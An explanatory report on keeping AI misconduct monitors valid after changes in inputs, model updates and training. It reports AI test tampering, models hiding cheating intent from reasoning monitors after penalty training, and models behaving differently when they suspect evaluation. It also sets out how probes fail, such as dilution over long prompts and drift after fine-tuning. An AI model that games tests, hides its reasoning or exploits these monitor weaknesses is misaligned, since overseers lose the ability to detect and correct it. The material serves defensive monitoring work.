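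Training can also lower the number of alarms while misconduct continues. Diario TI reports that OpenAI has observed models learning to hide misconduct when they received less reward for revealing it in their written reasoning. OpenAI therefore does not change a training example's reward or remove the example from training when it triggers the monitors.

To find out whether its probe tracks changes in tampering, the software company would have to record how much the flagged share changed with each of several updates to the agent, and use random audits to estimate how much tampering changed. Medical statisticians make a similar comparison across clinical trials to test whether a treatment's effect on a surrogate predicts its effect on the outcome. Thousands of labelled tasks from one version of the agent can establish the probe's sensitivity for that version, but they provide no examples of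 a change between versions.

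## Checking that a validation still holds in deployment

The software company measured its probe's sensitivity and false-alarm rate on the tasks and the agent it had at the time. New customers will bring different tasks, the agent may start to tamper more often or in new ways, and the developer will update the agent's weights. Statisticians say that a relation measured on one population transports to another if it also holds there. Which of the company's results transport depends on what has changed.

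### Four kinds of change

Suppose first that only the inputs change. The probe raises false alarms on 11% of clean tasks that involve test suites and on 1% of other clean tasks. When test-suite tasks made up 10% of clean tasks, the overall rate was 2%. If that share grows to 30%, the overall rate doubles to 4%, although the probe works as before on each kind of task. The company can therefore calculate the new overall rate by reweighting the existing rates by the new shares. It needs new labels only for kinds of task that were missing from the validation. It then has to set a new threshold.

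When only the base rate changes, sensitivity, false-alarm rate and AUROC stay the same. The company needs a new estimate of the base rate to correct its precision estimate and calibrated probabilities.

The relation between the signal and the target changes when the same score no longer means the same thing. For example, the agent might begin to mark failing tests as "skip" instead of deleting them, and the probe might catch only 30% of those cases. If half of all tampering took this form, sensitivity would fall from 80% to 55%. The false-alarm rate would stay the same, because clean tasks look the same, but the company would have to remeasure sensitivity, AUROC and calibration. The relation also changes if the company revises its rule for what counts as tampering, but then it can relabel old tasks and reuse their scores.

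The table shows a week under each of these changes, with everything else as before.

| | Sensitivity | False-alarm rate | Tasks flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original week | 80% | 2% | 2,390 | 16.7% |
| More test-suite work | 80% | 4% | 4,380 | 9.1% |
| Tampering in 1% of tasks | 80% | 2% | 2,780 | 28.8% |
| New form of tampering | 55% | 2% | 2,265 | 12.1% |

The new form of tampering does the most damage to the monitor and has the smallest effect on the number of alarms.

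An update to the monitored model can cause all three changes at once, because the new version may write different code and tamper at a different rate. It can also change the probe's score for the same text, since the activations depend on the model's weights. An output monitor that runs on a separate model would still give that text the same score. The labels on old transcripts remain valid after an update, so the company can run those transcripts through the new version and see whether the probe still separates them. But it needs new transcripts to learn how well the probe does on what the new version writes.

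### Longer inputs to Gemini

Google DeepMind's work on Gemini shows how badly probes can fail when only the inputs change. Kramár and colleagues trained probes on the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect prompts that ask for help with a cyberattack. The short attack prompts had fewer than 10,000 tokens. For the test, they also placed attack requests before, after or between whole code repositories. The long harmless prompts, built in a similar way from ordinary coding requests, averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

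They chose each probe's threshold using only short prompts. The table gives the results on test data. The overall error is a weighted average over nine data sets, with the most weight on false alarms on ordinary traffic.

| Monitor | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long ordinary prompts | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean over tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% | 6.18% |
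| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% | 3.53% |
| Attention probe, switched to a maximum after training | 8.4% | 0.0% | 44.0% | 21.93% |
| Probe trained and run with a maximum | 15.3% | 0.4% | 7.8% | 5.35% |
| Attention within sliding windows | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% | 2.64% |
| Probe designed by AlphaEvolve | 9.7% | 4.8% | 1.7% | 2.53% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts too | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% | 2.38% |
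| Gemini 2.5 Flash with a detection prompt | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% | 2.04% |

The attention probe missed one attack in ten on short prompts but almost nine in ten on long prompts, so a developer who tested it only on short prompts would have underestimated how many attacks it would miss on long ones.

Most of the failure comes from averaging over tokens, since a short attack barely changes the mean of a long prompt. An attention probe gives suspicious tokens more weight, so it can handle longer prompts, but their share of the total weight still shrinks as the prompt grows. If each of 20 suspicious tokens gets 150 times the weight of an ordinary one, together they get 75% of the total weight in a 1,000-token prompt and 0.3% in a 900,000-token prompt.

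Taking the maximum score avoids this dilution, but a single stray high score can then cause a false alarm. If each harmless token independently had a one-in-a-million chance of scoring above the threshold, a 10,000-token prompt would raise a false alarm 1% of the time and a 900,000-token prompt 59% of the time. Kramár and colleagues' preferred design takes attention-weighted averages within windows of ten tokens and then uses the highest average. Prompt length no longer dilutes an attack, and a stray high score is usually averaged with the scores of nine ordinary tokens.

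Kramár and colleagues say the attention probe tends to raise false alarms on long inputs. At the threshold they used, however, it raised none on long ordinary prompts and instead missed attacks. These accounts can both be true if a threshold low enough to catch the attacks would also have produced many false alarms. The version that switched to a maximum had the opposite problem: it missed fewer attacks, but its false-alarm rate was 44%.

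Another of the better designs came from AlphaEvolve, a Google system that uses language models to write and improve programs. It started from an attention probe and searched for variants with a lower weighted error. The choice of design mattered much more than the random starting point for training. Each design was trained from 100 starting points, and picking the best one on validation data cut the test error by 0.8 percentage points on average. The gap between the best design and the linear probe, each at its median start, was 3.9 points.

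#### More varied training data

Adding long prompts to the training data also worked, cutting the share of long attacks that the attention probe missed from 87.9% to 1.3%, with little change on short ones. But the activations for prompts of up to a million tokens did not fit in the processors' memory, and training cost 22 times as much. The windowed design had nearly the same overall error without the extra training cost.

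Kramár and colleagues conclude that a probe needs both a suitable design and varied training data to generalise broadly. Neither was enough for every shift they tested. The windowed probe missed 26% of attacks that emerge over several turns, even though its training data included such conversations. It missed 42% of attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as part of a story, which were absent from its training data, but only 2.4% of attacks disguised with published jailbreak methods. The prompted Flash model missed 14%, 21% and 9% of the same three groups. No monitor was best on every shift, so a developer has to know which of these shifts to expect in its traffic, and a single overall error rate doesn't provide that information.

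#### The cascade and its cost

The windowed probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as a prompted language model. Kramár and colleagues combined the two in a cascade with two thresholds. The probe clears requests that score below the lower threshold and flags those that score above the upper one. Only requests in between go to the language model. Unlike in a cascade where the second monitor confirms every alarm, the probe can raise one alone.

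When the language model, Flash, reviewed about 8% of the requests, the cascade had a lower test error than either the probe or Flash alone. A cascade also beat Flash alone at roughly a fiftieth of the inference cost. Sending more requests to Flash eventually raised the error, because the probe was more reliable at extreme scores. The error bars are wide and mostly overlap, so the cost saving is much better established than the accuracy gain.

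A cascade still misses any attack that its probe passes as harmless, and the mean-pooled probe would probably have passed nearly all the long ones. The software company should therefore run a test before its agent starts handling longer tasks, surrounding labelled cases of tampering with harmless history from the same repositories and checking how sensitivity and false alarms change with length.

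### Updates to the monitored model

Developers often change a model after release by quantising it (storing its weights at lower precision to save memory) or fine-tuning it on new data. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained probes on two open models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, then froze the probes and tested them again after 12 such updates.

The probes covered four targets: harmful requests, personal information in a prompt, high-stakes situations, and prompts that are unsafe rather than merely unsafe-sounding. Five of the updates were forms of quantisation. Six used LoRA, a fine-tuning method that keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small set of additional ones. Three of the six kept the additional weights separate, and three merged them into the model. The last update, QLoRA, quantised the model and then fine-tuned it. With six layers and five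 training samples for each probe, this gave 2,520 comparisons on the same held-out prompts.

Quantisation lowered AUROC only slightly. The median change was between −0.002 and −0.006, and only 1.9% of the comparisons showed a large drop, which Duan had defined beforehand as 0.05 or more. Large drops occurred in 43% of the comparisons after fine-tuning with LoRA and in 54% after QLoRA. AUROC ended below 0.70 in 13.75% of the comparisons in each fine-tuning family and in none of the 840 quantisation comparisons. Merging the adapters into the model made almost no difference, so the drops came from the new weights rather than from how they were served.

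The damage also depended on the target. The next table pools all the updates.

| Target | Median AUROC before | Median change in AUROC | Median change in sensitivity at 1% false alarms | Large drops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal information | 0.848 | −0.089 | −6.7 points | 57.1% |
| Harmful requests | 0.946 | −0.024 | −10.0 points | 35.9% |
| High stakes | 0.983 | −0.014 | −11.7 points | 21.0% |
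| Unsafe or only unsafe-sounding | 0.993 | −0.005 | −3.3 points | 7.9% |

The high-stakes probe's AUROC fell by only 0.014, but its sensitivity at a 1% false-alarm rate fell by nearly 12 percentage points. Each test had at most about 150 clean prompts, so the 1% limit depends on one or two of them and the sensitivity estimates are rough. The estimates also assume a threshold that still gives a 1% false-alarm rate after the update. If a company keeps its old threshold, its false-alarm rate may change too.

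#### Why fine-tuning does more harm

Quantisation methods are designed to keep the model's outputs the same, and Duan suggests that this usually keeps the activations nearly the same too. Fine-tuning has no such constraint. Suppose tampering adds (1, 0) to the coding agent's activations and the probe's weights are also (1, 0), so tampered tasks score 1. After fine-tuning, tampering might add (0.5, 0.87) instead. The agent still represents tampering as strongly as before, but the frozen probe now scores it only 0.5, so with a threshold of 0.7 it would miss every case.

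Duan found evidence of this kind of drift. New probes trained on the updated activations recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC across 42 comparisons, so the information was still in the activations. Duan did not establish which directions had moved, or why the probe for personal information degraded most. One likely reason is that some of the updates trained the model to handle personal information differently. But training the model to refuse unsafe requests barely affected the probe for unsafe prompts, so retraining a behaviour doesn't necessarily degrade the probe for it.

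#### Predicting which probes will fail

A company with many probes may want to know which to retest first after an update. Duan trained models to predict each probe's loss of AUROC from facts available before the update was tested, such as the type of update, the target, the layer and how cleanly the probe separated its training examples. Duan held out each family of updates in turn and predicted its effects from the others. The rank correlation between predicted and actual losses, which is 1 for a perfect ordering and 0 for none, averaged 0.72, compared with 0.58 for the best lookup table of past averages.

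The advantage was smaller for an unfamiliar target (0.67 against 0.62) and smaller still for an unfamiliar model (0.67 against 0.64), where there was only one other model to learn from. Much of the predictive power came from the target, layer and type of update alone. These rankings can set the order of the tests but can't replace them, because a probe with a low predicted loss may still fail.

#### Repair without labels

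Duan's least demanding repair needs no labels. It runs the same prompts through the old and new versions, fits a map from the new activations to the old ones, and applies the frozen probe to the mapped activations. In the example above, the map would rotate (0.5, 0.87) back to (1, 0). If h is the probe, φ′(x) is the new model's activations for input x, and A is the fitted map, the repaired score is h(Aφ′(x)).

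Duan tried this on 216 combinations, of which 111 needed repair, and counted all 111 as repaired. The criterion was lenient, because a probe only had to regain half the lost AUROC or climb back above 0.70, and so could pass while still clearly worse than before. Typical results were much better than this minimum. Probes for personal information returned to between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 originally, and probes for harmful requests returned to slightly above their original level. When Duan shuffled the pairs so that the map matched unrelated prompts, performance collapsed, which shows that not just any map would have helped.

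Duan also reports that no probe needed its scores recalibrated. Duan judged repairs by AUROC, which an increasing calibration map doesn't change, so recalibration could never have counted as a repair. The result doesn't show whether the probabilities were still right. After realignment, a company still has to check its calibration map and its threshold.

The method also requires both versions to have the same architecture and to split text into tokens the same way. A new generation of model usually meets neither condition, so its developer would need to train and validate a new probe. Nearly all of Duan's tests read activations at the end of the prompt. In the 12 comparisons where the probe read the response, AUROC fell by 0.082, compared with 0.030 for the prompt. The coding company's probe reads what the agent writes, so it may be more fragile than the main results suggest.

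### Behaviour in tests and in production

Test cases may not resemble production, even with the same model and monitor, because a model that suspects it is being tested may act differently. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, measured this difference for six OpenAI models. They compared results from a safety test, in which an agent encounters a warning during a long task and should respect it, with similar situations in de-identified Codex records.

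All six models respected the warning less often in the test than in production, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). This is the opposite of what one might expect if models behave better when they know someone is watching. In 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases, and in 4.6% to 23.5% of production cases, the models wrote in their reasoning that they were being evaluated.

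Whether the models respected the warning apparently depended on what they thought the test was for. They respected it in 46.1% of test cases overall, in 61.3% when they correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, and in 22.8% when they thought it was about resisting prompt injection (malicious instructions planted in the material an agent reads). Models that expected planted instructions may have dismissed the warning as one of them.

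These percentages alone could reflect differences between the cases, but Hsu and Arnesen also ran an experiment. Telling the agent only that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the correct purpose or a wrong one moved the success rate substantially, up or down. This is evidence that the agent's guess about the purpose affects its success rate, at least in the test. The guess may not explain the whole gap, because the test and production cases are only approximately matched.

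The test was still useful for comparing models, since OpenAI reports that those with better scores tended to do better in production too. But the gap between test and production results differs by as much as 27 points between models, so a model could lead another by 20 points in the test and trail it in production. Six models are too few to estimate how often this happens.

Other studies disagree on the direction of the effect. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites one in which models that mentioned being tested often behaved more safely, and another in which adding or removing such remarks changed open models' answers little, if at all. A developer therefore can't apply a standard correction to test results. The gap may also change with each release. OpenAI's system card, as thezvi quotes it, reports more signs of evaluation awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra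 than in GPT-6 Astra.

The difference in reasoning is a potential confounder for a monitor. A developer who takes examples of misconduct from tests and clean examples from production could end up with a probe that detects "this looks like a test". Based on the rates Infobae reports, such a probe might reach an AUROC of about 0.9 without detecting any misconduct. Both the misconduct and the clean examples should therefore include cases from tests and from production.

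Replaying real conversations with a new model reduces the problem. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* reports that models took these replays for evaluations about as rarely as they did real conversations in production. The study also compared two ways of predicting the rates of 11 kinds of misbehaviour, each of which had become at least 1.5 times more or less common since the previous model. For eight of the 11, the replays gave a closer prediction than the previous model's production rates. This is encouraging, but a method no better than using the old rates would do at least this well by chance about one time in nine. Outsiders will find the check hard to repeat because, as OpenAI acknowledges, they generally have no access to production data.

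### Training against the signal

A developer can also make a signal unreliable by using it in training. In a 2025 study at OpenAI, Bowen Baker and colleagues penalised a model whenever a monitor found an intention to cheat in its written reasoning. With enough of this training, the model kept cheating but stopped writing down the intention, so the monitor could no longer detect the cheating. OpenAI has reported similar effects in later models.

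The relation can break even if the model doesn't learn to hide anything. Suppose the software company penalises its agent for every flagged task, and training eliminates the 400 cases a week the probe catches but leaves the 100 it misses. Tampering falls by 80%, but the probe's sensitivity falls from 80% to zero. If half of the 400 cases instead turned into forms the probe can't recognise, 300 cases would remain, still with no true alarms. Either way, the company can't use the drop in alarms to tell how much tampering remains. Choosing between versions of the agent by their alarm counts has a similar but weaker effect.

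OpenAI found that some training meant only to improve capabilities made its models reason more about how they were graded or overseen, which it calls metagaming. A monitor that reads the models' reasoning may therefore need to be validated again after such training, even if nobody trained against it.

### A routine for revalidation

The company should write down in advance which events require a new check, since the people who want to release an update will be tempted to decide it is minor.

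| Event | Check before relying on the monitor again |
|---|---|
| Quantisation | Rescore a sample of old labelled tasks and compare AUROC and false alarms |
| Fine-tuning | Rescore all old labelled tasks, realign or retrain the probe, set a new threshold and audit new traffic |
| New generation of model | Train a new probe and repeat the whole validation |
| New tools, customers or task lengths | Label new tasks and report error rates separately for them |
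| Changed definition of the target | Relabel old tasks and recalculate every metric |
| Serious case that the monitor missed | Look for similar cases among unflagged tasks |
| Training or model selection that used the signal | Discard the old sensitivity and audit unflagged tasks |

The order of the first two rows follows from Duan's results. Fine-tuning spoiled so many probes that testing after it should be automatic, while quantisation spoiled few enough that a spot check is enough. Rescoring old tasks takes only computing time, so the company can do it before release. It should keep the transcripts, labels and original scores for this, with a record of which agent and probe versions produced them.

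#### Fresh labels

Reviewers already label every flagged task, which gives the company a running measure of precision. If the agent begins to mark tests as "skip", the 400 confirmed cases a week will fall to 275. This drop has two possible explanations. The probe may be catching 55% of 500 cases, or it may still be catching 80% of about 344. Only labels from unflagged tasks can show which is correct. In a random 5% of those tasks, reviewers would expect to find about 11 cases of tampering if sensitivity had fallen, and three or four if tampering had become rarer.

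The audit should therefore continue at a low level between updates and increase for a few weeks after each one. The company should also keep a fixed set of old cases to rescore, because a random audit reflects current traffic but contains few true cases. The fixed set contains many, though it gradually becomes out of date.

#### Drift statistics and what they miss

A drift statistic compares the distribution of inputs, activations or scores in two periods. One common choice, the population stability index, sorts the scores into bins and computes

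PSI = Σ (p_i − q_i) ln(p_i/q_i),

where q_i is the old share of cases in bin i and p_i is the new share. A widespread rule of thumb treats values below 0.1 as unimportant.

That rule would miss both changes at the company. With two bins, flagged and unflagged, the growth in test-suite work gives a PSI of only 0.012, even though it nearly doubles the reviewers' workload, and the new form of tampering gives 0.00007. Flagged tasks are such a small share of the total that large relative changes in their number hardly affect the index.

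Comparing the weekly number of alarms with its normal variation works better for detecting the change in workload, where the increase from 2,390 to 4,380 is unmistakable. The new form of tampering lowers the number by 125, about 2.6 times the variation expected from chance alone. But a drop in test-suite work from 10% to just under 9% of clean tasks would lower it by the same amount, so the company couldn't conclude much from the decrease.

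Drift statistics also react to harmless changes. If a new customer writes in another programming language, the distribution of activations may shift a lot while the probe works as well as before. The company should label some tasks when it sees drift, and keep labeling even when it sees none. A more specific check is to run the same prompts through the old and new versions of the agent, which isolates the update's effect on the probe's scores because the text is identical.

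#### Outcomes that arrive late

Because customers' bug reports can arrive months after a task, recent weeks tend to look better than older ones. Suppose customers eventually report 40 of the 100 cases that the probe misses in a week, but only 10 within the first month. A week from a month ago will appear to have a quarter as many missed cases as a week from a year ago, even if nothing has changed. The company should compare weeks at the same age, for example by counting only the reports received within 30 days of each task.

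The company also shouldn't label a task clean just because nobody has complained yet, since customers may never notice the most subtle tampering. Late reports are most useful for checking the auditors. If a customer reports tampering in a task that an auditor had passed, the company has found an error that the audit itself could not have revealed.

#### When to withdraw a monitor

The company should also fix its criteria for withdrawal before it sees the results. Suppose it requires a sensitivity of at least 70% and will withdraw the probe once the whole 95% interval lies below that. If true sensitivity has fallen to 55%, the 5% audit would typically give an interval of 41% to 71% after one week and 45% to 67% after two, so the company would withdraw the probe at the end of the second week. Waiting for certainty keeps a probe that may have weakened in use for longer, so for more dangerous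 behaviour the company could withdraw it as soon as the lower end of the interval falls below 70%.

Other reasons to doubt that a validation still holds don't require a new estimate of sensitivity. One is that the agent has been fine-tuned and nobody has retested the probe since. Another is that the false-alarm rate is so high that reviewers can't read all the alarms, which leaves the tasks they skip effectively unmonitored.

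The company can keep running a withdrawn monitor and reviewing its alarms, since a probe that catches 55% of tampering still finds 275 cases a week. But the company must stop treating an unflagged task as probably clean and stop using the number of alarms to decide whether the agent is safe enough for new work. Until a replacement passes validation, it can audit more tasks, run the output monitor on everything or make the test files read-only.

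Sometimes the right response is to restrict the agent as well. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how a model built for long tasks failed, during limited internal use, in ways that existing tests had not covered. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from those failures, and added monitoring of whole sequences of actions before restoring limited access.
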